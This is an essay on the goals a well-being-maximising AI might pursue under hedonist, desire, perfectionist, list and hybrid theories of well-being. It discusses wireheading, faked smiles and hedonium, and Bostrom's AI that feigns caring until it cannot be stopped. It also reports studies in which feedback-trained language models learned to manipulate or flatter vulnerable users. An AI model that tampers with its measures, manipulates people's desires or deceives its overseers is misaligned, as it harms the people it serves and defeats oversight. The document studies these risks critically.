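Hibbard warned against reducing happiness to a single number such as an average. Suppose two people score 2 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 6, and a machine could raise it to 10 by killing the unhappier person. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) proposed that machines should keep counting people who die, giving them the lowest score. Killing the unhappier person would then lower the average to 5. Hibbard also proposed that machines should help the least happy people first, and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction with life than to immediate pleasure.

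### The tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2003 that a machine could satisfy the original goal with a euphoria drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes the best-known version of the objection, from 2008, in which Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The plan would seem to work at first, because a weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people.

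In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), Hibbard argued that the objection contradicted itself, because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. He had also argued, in a 2003 email, that an intelligent machine would come to connect happiness with family life, friends, freedom and meaningful work. A baby loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, and later values much more about her. Hibbard loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

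In the 2006 email thread *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky replied that greater intelligence would not correct a wrongly learned goal. He told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken in cloudy weather. A network the size of a galaxy could have learned the same thing from those photographs. Similarly, a machine that can't yet make molecular smiley faces during training is never corrected for making them. Once it can make them, the many false smiles outweigh people's frowns.

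Hibbard is right that a superintelligent machine could tell the difference, but it would act on the difference only if its goal depended on doing so, and that goal comes from the recogniser built in during the second step. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) connects this with the philosopher David Hume's observation that facts about how the world is don't settle how it ought to be.

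In the same thread, Hibbard cited a revised design from 2004 that replaces the fixed recogniser. The machine continually relearns what happiness looks like, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. The new design has much the same weakness, since a machine that can manufacture smiles could presumably manufacture agreement too.

Both sides also assume that a machine rewarded for smiles would want smiles. A contributor to the online discussion *Another response is "The AI paralyzes your face into smiling"* expects it to acquire habits instead, such as telling jokes when people are near. This is close to Turner's view of reward. Yudkowsky's scenario is therefore most convincing for a machine that plans how to maximise the recogniser's output.

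### The error Hibbard accepted

Hibbard eventually found a different fault in his plan. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he admitted that a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy (Hibbard, 2012), and he then considered the argument about smiley faces moot. His later book illustrates the error with a machine that earns reward by helping someone, then operates on that person's brain so that the reward arrives whether or not the machine helps.

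The book's remedy is to have people's present selves judge possible futures. Let *u*<sub>now</sub>(*F*) be the value a person's present self would give a future *F*, and *u*<sub>later</sub>(*F*) the value their future self would give it. If someone would rate life on a permanent electrode at 0.1 today but at 1 after the operation, a machine that maximises *u*<sub>later</sub> has a reason to implant the electrode, whereas one that maximises *u*<sub>now</sub> values that future at only 0.1. Hibbard also averages only over people who exist now, so that the machine gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

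The machine would update these values regularly, because Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if the prejudices of past centuries ran the world. The remedy depends on accurate models of what each person would say about futures they have never seen. It also changes the goal, because a machine that maximises *u*<sub>now</sub> pursues whatever people rate highly, which may not give them the most pleasure.

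### Three outcomes a hedonist would judge differently

Smiling dolls, electrodes and a universe of blissful minds are different kinds of failure, if they are failures at all, though they can look alike.

A machine might fake the signs of happiness. Bostrom (2014) discusses programmers who give an AI happiness as its final goal in *Superintelligence*, and notes that goals such as justice or freedom raise similar problems. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes several of his cases. A machine told to make people smile could paralyse their faces in a permanent grin. If the programmers forbade it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. People need not feel any better in either case, so a hedonist would also call this a failure. Both cases are kinds of input tampering, because the machine corrupts a measurement.

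It might instead produce real pleasure. Bostrom's machine, if told to make people happy, could put electrodes in their pleasure centres and leave the current on. If the current causes liking as well as wanting, hedonism implies that each person is better off. When a correspondent raised this case in 2006, Hibbard replied that most people wouldn't recognise such a life as satisfying in the long term, because it would lack love, work and conversation. This objection is reasonable, but a strict hedonist can't make it.

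Finally, the machine might replace people with what Bostrom calls *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom suggests that a machine might save resources by building minds without memory, perception or language, or by having many minds share most of their machinery. People would probably die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently.

Hedonism about well-being doesn't by itself support replacing people with minimal minds that feel pleasure, since the people who die lose all their future pleasure. Supporting it also requires the claim that the best outcome is the one with the largest total of pleasure minus pain, whoever feels it. Suppose the resources that give one person 10 units of pleasure could run 1,000 minimal minds with 8 units each. Replacing the person raises the total from 10 to 8,000 but lowers the average from 10 to 8. If each new mind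 had 12 units, replacement would also raise the average.

| Outcome | Does pleasure increase? | Better for people now alive, according to hedonism? | Better according to a simple hedonist total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked signs of happiness | No | No | No |
| Electrode or drug | Yes, if it causes liking | Yes | Yes, though replacement may score higher |
| Hedonium | Yes, in new minds | No | Yes |

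Replacement could also be a case of faking. If the designers defined pleasure as a high reward signal, the machine could fill the universe with devices that keep such a signal at its maximum but feel nothing.

### A genie that enforces moral theories

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that pleasure is not the only goal that goes wrong in this way. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce any consistent set of moral principles throughout the universe. They call it a Golem Genie, after a creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told. It has enough power to use methods nobody expects, and it follows its instructions literally, without common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm think a powerful AI would resemble it, and consider what it might do with several simple goals:

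- To maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny digital minds that repeat a single experience. If the designers defined pleasure by what happens in human brains, it might rewire people to feel the greatest pleasure while lying motionless on the ground.
- To minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone.
- To satisfy as many human desires as possible, it might rewire people to want only to lie quietly. This would be easier than building a utopia, because people's present desires are inconsistent and conflict with those of others.

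This is a strong argument against giving a powerful machine any of these goals. A theory can give sensible advice about the choices people normally face and still recommend something terrible when far more becomes possible. The argument is weaker support for the claim that pleasure isn't the only good. Muehlhauser and Helm infer that claim from people's dislike of the worlds such a machine would create, and surveys about the experience machine show that similar reactions depend heavily on how the scenario is described.

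Critics also ask why such a clever machine would take its instructions so literally. Bostrom answers that it might understand what the programmers meant and still not care, because its goal is to make people happy, not to follow the programmers' intentions. It might even pretend to care until nobody could stop it. According to the IEET article, one critic, Richard Loosemore, replies that this assumes a style of AI that developers need not build. Hoang's chess experiment gives the critics some support, since a clearer description of the task led a model to give up wins it could have had. But that model was not a powerful optimiser with a fixed goal.

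Designers could ask for a limited amount of happiness instead of the maximum. Bostrom doubts that this would help, because a machine could never be completely certain that it had reached the target, and might keep using resources to reduce its doubt. The designers could tell it to stop at 95 per cent confidence, but it might still reach that level by a method they would hate.

### Bliss with variety

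The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, but doesn't want people to become wireheads. *Wirehead Hedonism* contrasts electrical stimulation of the brain with lifelong well-being that varies in degree. Genetic engineering would raise people's hedonic set-point, the level to which their mood tends to return after good or bad events. Some things would still please them more than others, so they could keep learning and making choices.

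*Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019) suggests why raising people's hedonic set-point appeals to them more than *utilitronium*, matter that produces the greatest possible bliss. Someone with a higher set-point would keep most of their values and memories, while uniform bliss wouldn't seem to be their own. Pearce's proposal also avoids the problem raised by Butler's account of pleasure, since people would still have interests to enjoy.

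A machine that maximised total pleasure would have no reason to preserve a blissful civilisation if uniform bliss produced more. On HedWeb, Pearce accepts that classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, would oblige a superintelligence to destroy such a civilisation and replace it with utilitronium. He considers his own negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to preventing suffering, less dangerous. He argues that it would favour a wonderful future because it aims to remove even the faint regret that life could have been better. But killing everyone painlessly would also remove that regret, so his argument doesn't answer Muehlhauser and Helm.

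A classical utilitarian can accept the conclusion. If the new minds feel pleasure, their pleasure counts as much as anyone's, and the wish to preserve humanity may be partiality towards our own kind. Pearce and Bostrom describe compromises. Pearce would leave an island of varied, blissful lives and turn the rest of the reachable universe into utilitronium, a compromise he calls "theoretically inelegant". Bostrom would set aside the Milky Way for humanity, leaving about a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium.

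The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) that the other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the choice is only about the Milky Way, which might hold 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings or 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones. Keeping the preserve would give up 10<sup>21</sup> happier lives for each life in it. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but doubts that it is consistent with giving morality great weight. His objection works against anyone who judges outcomes only by total happiness. People who still want the preserve have a reason to doubt that the total is all that matters to them.

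Hedonists also don't have to accept that a machine may force pleasure on people. Hedonism is a theory of what is good for someone, and it leaves open what others may do to that person. A hedonist could think an electrode would benefit a neighbour and still believe that nobody may insert it without the neighbour's consent. But a machine that simply maximised total happiness would consider consent only for its effects on pleasure and pain, so designers would have to add a consent requirement as a separate limit. They would also have to stop the machine from manipulating people into agreeing.

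### What training on approval does now

Nobody has built a machine that maximises happiness, but developers train chatbots partly on people's approval. This training might teach chatbots to change what people feel or want, because doing so earns approval. Recent studies support parts of this hypothesis.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models to get good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this improved their ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some settings, but made the manipulation subtler in others. A language model played the users,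 so the experiment doesn't measure how often such training would affect real people.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers more highly and were more willing to use the flattering model again. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions, not what participants later did, and didn't test whether training on approval had made the models flattering.

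In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This suggests that a model rewarded for approval can learn to flatter. The diagnosis is the company's own and the update included several changes, so the case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. A model can also learn flattery simply because people like it, so the case does not show that a deployed system learned to change people's feelings or desires in order to win their approval later.

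## What would perfectionist and other accounts of well-being have a machine pursue?

If pleasure is all that matters, as *hedonism* holds, a machine that gave people constant bliss would be doing them good. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, compared hedonism with two rivals. *Desire theory* is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. *Objective-list theory* is the view that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. *Perfectionism*, which goes back to Aristotle, is the view that people live well by developing and exercising characteristically human capacities. Each theory would give a machine a different goal, with different opportunities for cheating.

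### What perfectionists value

Perfectionism has few defenders today and plenty of critics, as Bradford (2016), in *Problems for Perfectionism*, acknowledges. von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success*, explains that a complete version needs three parts:

1. A principle: developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature is good for a human being.
2. An account of which capacities are central.
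3. An account of what developing and exercising them involves.

Thomas Hurka focuses on capacities essential to being human, such as theoretical rationality, the capacity to form beliefs for good reasons. In Hurka's account, exercising it to a high degree means having many justified true beliefs that are related in complex ways, which explains why knowledge is good for people. Bradford focuses instead on capacities characteristic of humans, including practical rationality, which people use to make plans, and the will, which they use to persevere. Bradford's book *Achievement* builds on this. According to the summary in *Agents and Achievement*, an achievement is a difficult enough activity that a person competently brings about, such as running a marathon. Other perfectionists add emotional, social and sensory capacities.

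Someone who lies still with an electrode in their brain makes no plans, overcomes no difficulties and learns nothing. Kauppinen (2023), in *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, says that perfectionists want a life fit for a being capable of more than "lying on the couch and being stimulated for pleasure". They object that the person does almost nothing besides feel pleasure, but they needn't think the pleasure itself is bad.

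This objection depends on which capacities count. Feeling pleasure is also a human capacity, and someone with an electrode exercises it constantly. Prinzing argues in *Explanatory perfectionism* that perfectionism is compatible with hedonism because it can explain why pleasure is good. If people are fundamentally subjects of experience, they fulfil their nature by having good experiences. A perfectionist who believed this would have no reason to object to the electrode. But Prinzing thinks people are also living organisms, rational agents and social beings, so health, the successful pursuit of goals and close relationships are good for them as well. So designers who told a machine to help people fulfil their nature would also have to tell it what that nature is.

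### Achievement inside a simulation

Nozick's experience machine is a harder case for perfectionists than the electrode. Suppose someone in the machine spends years on a novel. If the machine puts finished sentences into her mind, she barely exercises her capacities. But if it simulates only her surroundings and she must find the words herself, she may think and persevere as much as any other novelist. A perfectionist who values only the exercise of capacities should then say that her work does her as much good as it would outside the machine.

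Von Kriegstein raises a similar problem about ordinary life. Two equally strong candidates apply to the same university in successive years. The university admits the first but rejects the second, because in the second year it reserved unusually many places for rowers. Only the first has achieved something, yet both exercised their capacities equally well. Similarly, someone who reasons well from misleading evidence ends up with a false belief. If only the exercise of capacities matters, perfectionism can't explain why achievement is better than competent failure, or knowledge better than a reasonable mistake.

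Kauppinen's solution is *telic* perfectionism, the view that people flourish by achieving the aims implicit in their capacities. Practical reason aims at competently bringing about something valuable, and theoretical reason aims at understanding. If two people work equally well on a room-temperature superconductor and only one succeeds, that person is better off. Kauppinen also imagines an archer who shoots well at a target that turns out to be a projection and vanishes. The archer arguably hasn't failed, but has missed out on a good.

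By the same reasoning, a doctor who cures simulated patients misses the good of curing real ones. But a mathematical proof worked out in a simulation is still a proof. Telic perfectionists can therefore value some of what people do in an experience machine, as long as its value doesn't depend on things the machine only simulates.

Von Kriegstein doubts that this kind of solution works, because even if a capacity aims at success, people who succeed haven't necessarily exercised it better than people who fail. This objection is weaker against Kauppinen, who says that achieving the aim is what is good. But Kauppinen needs a reason to accept this account of flourishing besides its giving the right answer about success.

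### Pain and the usual list of goods

Simple versions of perfectionism have trouble explaining why pain is bad. Fletcher, in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, points out that a toothache exercises a person's sensory capacities as much as a pleasant massage does. If exercising them is good, the toothache should be good too. Richard Kraut has suggested that pain is bad because it shows that the sensory system is disordered. That fits pain in a missing limb, but a toothache is bad even though the nerves are usually working properly.

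Bradford offers a better explanation. Nearly everyone aims to feel good, so someone in pain is failing to achieve an aim, which is a failure of practical rationality. But pain is also bad for infants, who probably don't have such an aim yet. Kauppinen replies that the aim comes with the pain itself. An unpleasant feeling directs the person to get rid of it, and this aim is frustrated as long as the feeling lasts.

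The dispute would matter to anyone who gave a machine a perfectionist goal. A machine that valued only the exercise of reason would treat pain as bad only when it interfered with thinking. It might even withhold a painkiller that made a patient drowsy. Parfit mentions that Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred to think clearly, but the machine would be making that choice for someone else.

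Perfectionists often argue that their theory explains why the usual goods belong on an objective list. Von Kriegstein replies that it does so only because they adjust it to fit the list. For example, people could develop their capacities to produce elaborate sweat stains or devise sophisticated tortures. Perfectionists can define the central human capacities to exclude these, but if they do so because the results look wrong, the list is supporting the theory instead of the other way round. The reply is strong against that argument, though the basic principle could still be true. It also suggests a danger in giving a machine only the principle, since the machine might decide that some worthless or cruel capacity was central.

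### Could a machine make people excellent?

A machine with a perfectionist goal might push people into improving themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) notes that many perfectionist goods require self-direction. Nobody can force another person into a real friendship, for example, though they can provide conditions that make friendships likely. People also have different talents, so perfectionists needn't want everyone to live the same way.

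This gives the machine a reason to avoid coercion when coercion doesn't work. If forcing a child to practise the piano did develop the child's abilities, the machine would need some further reason to refrain, such as the need to protect the child's capacity for self-direction as well.

Some perfectionists also give extra weight to the greatest achievements. If a life's value is the square of its level of achievement, raising a gifted musician from level 9 to level 10 adds 100 − 81 = 19, while raising a beginner from level 1 to level 4 adds 16 − 1 = 15. A machine that could help only one of them would help the musician, although the beginner would improve by three times as many levels.

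### Getting what one wants

Desire theorists avoid imposing an ideal on people because they hold that each person's own desires determine what is good for them. Parfit shows that the theory needs limits. Suppose someone meets a sick stranger and strongly wants them to recover. The stranger recovers, but the two never meet again. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes the first person's life go better. Parfit therefore considers the *Success Theory*, which counts only desires about one's own life. If someone wants not to be deceived, deception is bad for them even if they never find out. On this view, the experience machine is bad for anyone who wants their achievements and friendships to be real.

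The case of new desires is less clear. Parfit imagines giving someone an addictive drug that brings no pleasure. They wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, and always have one ready. A *summative* theory adds up all desires. If the craving has strength 10 and their wish not to be an addict has strength 3, each day adds 10 − 3 = 7 to the total, so the theory implies that the drug makes their life better. Parfit finds this implausible and prefers *global* theories, which count only desires about a whole life or a substantial part of it. The addict would rather not be addicted, so a global theory implies that the drug is bad for them.

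Life satisfaction surveys measure something similar. Plant (2020) argues in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* that theories equating well-being with life satisfaction are really global desire theories. A machine that maximised scores on such a survey could do so by improving people's lives or by persuading them to expect less.

### When the machine changes the desires

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies machines that can change what people want. In its model, a person evaluates the machine's actions with a reward function that depends on the person's current state of mind, which those actions can change.

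In one example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first viewing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later viewing at 100. After three viewings, his evaluations total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a machine that adds them up as he makes them will convert him. Yet Bob originally wanted never to see such material, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist.

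Using Bob's original desires would solve this problem but create others. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A machine that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and value each further step at −10, but the machine will keep encouraging him. More generally, a machine that always serves people's original desires can't respect a sensible change of mind.

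A more cautious rule allows the machine to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of desires the person could come to have. In Bob's case, no action meets this condition. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Changing someone's desires so that they are easier to satisfy resembles reward-function tampering, because the machine's success is measured by those desires. The experience machine is more like input tampering, because it leaves people's desires alone but gives them false information about whether those desires have come true. A Success Theorist can easily explain what is wrong with giving false information, but has more trouble explaining what is wrong with changing the desires, because the person may really get what they now want.

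Parfit's global theories don't fully solve this. They give the right answer about the drug because the addict still wishes to be free of it. If a machine removed this wish too, only the person's original desire would count against the drug. Parfit also suggests comparing how glad people would be to have had each alternative. If someone would be only mildly glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, reading gives them the better evening. A machine could exploit this test by making people extremely glad about whatever it had chosen for them.

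People's desires can also shrink without anyone intending it. The philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argued that people who lack opportunities may adapt by no longer wanting them. Such *adaptive preferences* make a deprived life look satisfactory to a desire theorist. Kauppinen notes that perfectionists can still call it a bad life, because the person has no chance to use important capacities.

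Not every change in desires is harmful, since parents and teachers change what children want all the time. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction, so an AI system that people use often will unavoidably influence their preferences. They propose judging this influence by several standards, including whether people endorse the change on reflection, whether it rests on good information, and whether it involves manipulation. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that systems with more influence over preferences should face stricter requirements, such as making changes reversible and using independent measures of well-being.

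These requirements are sensible, but a machine that can change people's desires may also be able to change what they endorse on reflection. An independent measure would help only if it measured something other than whether people get what they want, but desire theorists think nothing else is good for people in itself.

Designers could have a machine pursue what people would want if they were well informed. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition*, is based on what humanity would want if people were wiser and had more time to think. But nobody can observe these desires, so the machine would have to predict them. Parfit also mentions John Rawls's example of a man who could do important mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass, even though he knows all the facts. If counting grass isn't the best life for him, then satisfying someone's informed desires doesn't always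 give them the best life.

### Lists, and views that combine value with enjoyment

An objective-list theorist can say that the mathematics would be better for him. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, rational activity and awareness of true beauty, and his examples of bad things include betrayal, manipulation and the loss of liberty. *The Elements of Well-Being* defends a list of five goods: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. It tests each good much as Crisp tested contact with reality, by comparing two lives that differ, as far as possible, only in how much of that good they contain.

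List theorists who count autonomy as part of well-being have a direct objection to machines that change what people want. *The Elements of Well-Being* says that if Jack controls Jill's choices by controlling her value judgements, she lacks autonomy. She would be worse off in that respect even if she got everything she then wanted.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes a common objection: a person might have no interest at all in something on the list, and it is odd to insist that it benefits them anyway. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the practical questions of who should write the list and whether anyone may disregard preferences that conflict with it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) is more optimistic, arguing that people's disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow and that an AI aligned with their real interests would not help them harm themselves.

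*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) turns a list of seven areas of life into a test for language models. The areas are character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The 1,229 questions come from sources such as academic papers and professional licensing exams. Some have correct answers, and other language models grade the answers to the rest. The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. With two areas, for example, scores of 90 and 40 have an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of √(90 × 40) = 60. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100.

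The benchmark's definition of flourishing depends heavily on who chose its areas. Tyler VanderWeele, whose work supplied most of the seven, regarded religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a main component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a separate area, partly because of research by Barna, an organisation that studies faith and culture. The benchmark grades what models write, so a high score doesn't show that anyone's life has improved.

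Parfit suggests that hedonists and list theorists may each be half right. On this *hybrid* view, what is good for people is to engage in worthwhile activities and strongly want to be doing so. Knowledge that brings no enjoyment has little or no value, and the same is true of pleasure in something worthless. If a machine multiplied enjoyment by worth, an electrode that gave 10 units of enjoyment but had no worth would score 10 × 0 = 0.

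The philosopher Joseph Raz holds a similar view, that people do well by successfully pursuing worthwhile goals. *The Elements of Well-Being* objects that a drink someone savours before bed makes their life slightly better, even if it has nothing to do with their goals. This seems right, and suggests multiplication is too strict. But a machine that added the two scores instead could make up for a lack of any worthwhile activity with enough pleasure.

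A hybrid goal doesn't necessarily prevent manipulation either. A machine could use a drug to make someone love an activity that was worthwhile and easy to provide. The person would then be doing something valuable that they strongly wanted to do, so the hybrid theorist would need to count manipulation as a separate harm.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes drawing on all these theories instead of choosing one. It notes that training on people's preferences can conflict with well-being, for instance when people prefer quick answers to real understanding. To avoid paternalism, the researchers want users and communities to decide what kind of flourishing an AI should support. This addresses who chooses, but someone still has to decide how much each chosen good counts when those goods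 conflict.

### One machine, several goals

Suppose a machine looks after a retired history teacher who lives alone. She misses her former pupils and hopes to write a history of her town. For each theory, the table gives an invented example of a goal the machine might be given and a shortcut that most people would say does her no good.

| Theory | What the machine scores | Its evidence | A cheap shortcut | What the theory implies about the shortcut |
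|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure minus pain | Her face, voice and reports | Give her a drug that makes her smile and say she is happy but feel no better | Failure |
| Desire theory, summative | The strength of the desires it fulfils | Her requests and choices | Create a daily craving and satisfy it | Success |
| Desire theory, global | How well her life matches what she wants from it | Interviews about her life | Persuade her that she never wanted to write a book | Failure by her old desires, success by her new ones |
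| Objective list | Friendship, knowledge, achievement, autonomy and pleasure | Letters, quizzes and finished chapters | Invent a former pupil who writes to her every week | Failure, apart from any pleasure she gets |
| Perfectionism | How far she develops and uses her capacities | The difficulty and quality of her work | Write the chapters and record them as hers | Failure |
| Hybrid | Worthwhile activities that she enjoys | Her work and how she seems to feel about it | Write the chapters and let her enjoy believing that they are hers | Failure |

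The invented pupil would be a harder case for a perfectionist. If the teacher wrote long, thoughtful replies, she would be exercising her memory, judgement and sympathy, so a perfectionist who valued only the exercise of capacities would have little to object to. Kauppinen could still say the teacher was missing out on a good, like the archer whose target was a projection.

If the goal is friendship rather than pleasure, the machine succeeds only if the teacher has a real friend. But if its score depends on letters from a friend, it can raise the score by writing them itself. This is input tampering, as drugging her into smiling would be. Knowledge and achievement have the same weakness, since the machine could give her the quiz answers or write her chapters.

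Goals that depend on reality may be easier to fake in one respect. If the drug made the teacher smile without making her feel better, she would know how she felt and could say so if the drug let her. But she has no such knowledge of whether her pupil exists. She believes the letters, so asking her about the friendship would only produce more false evidence.
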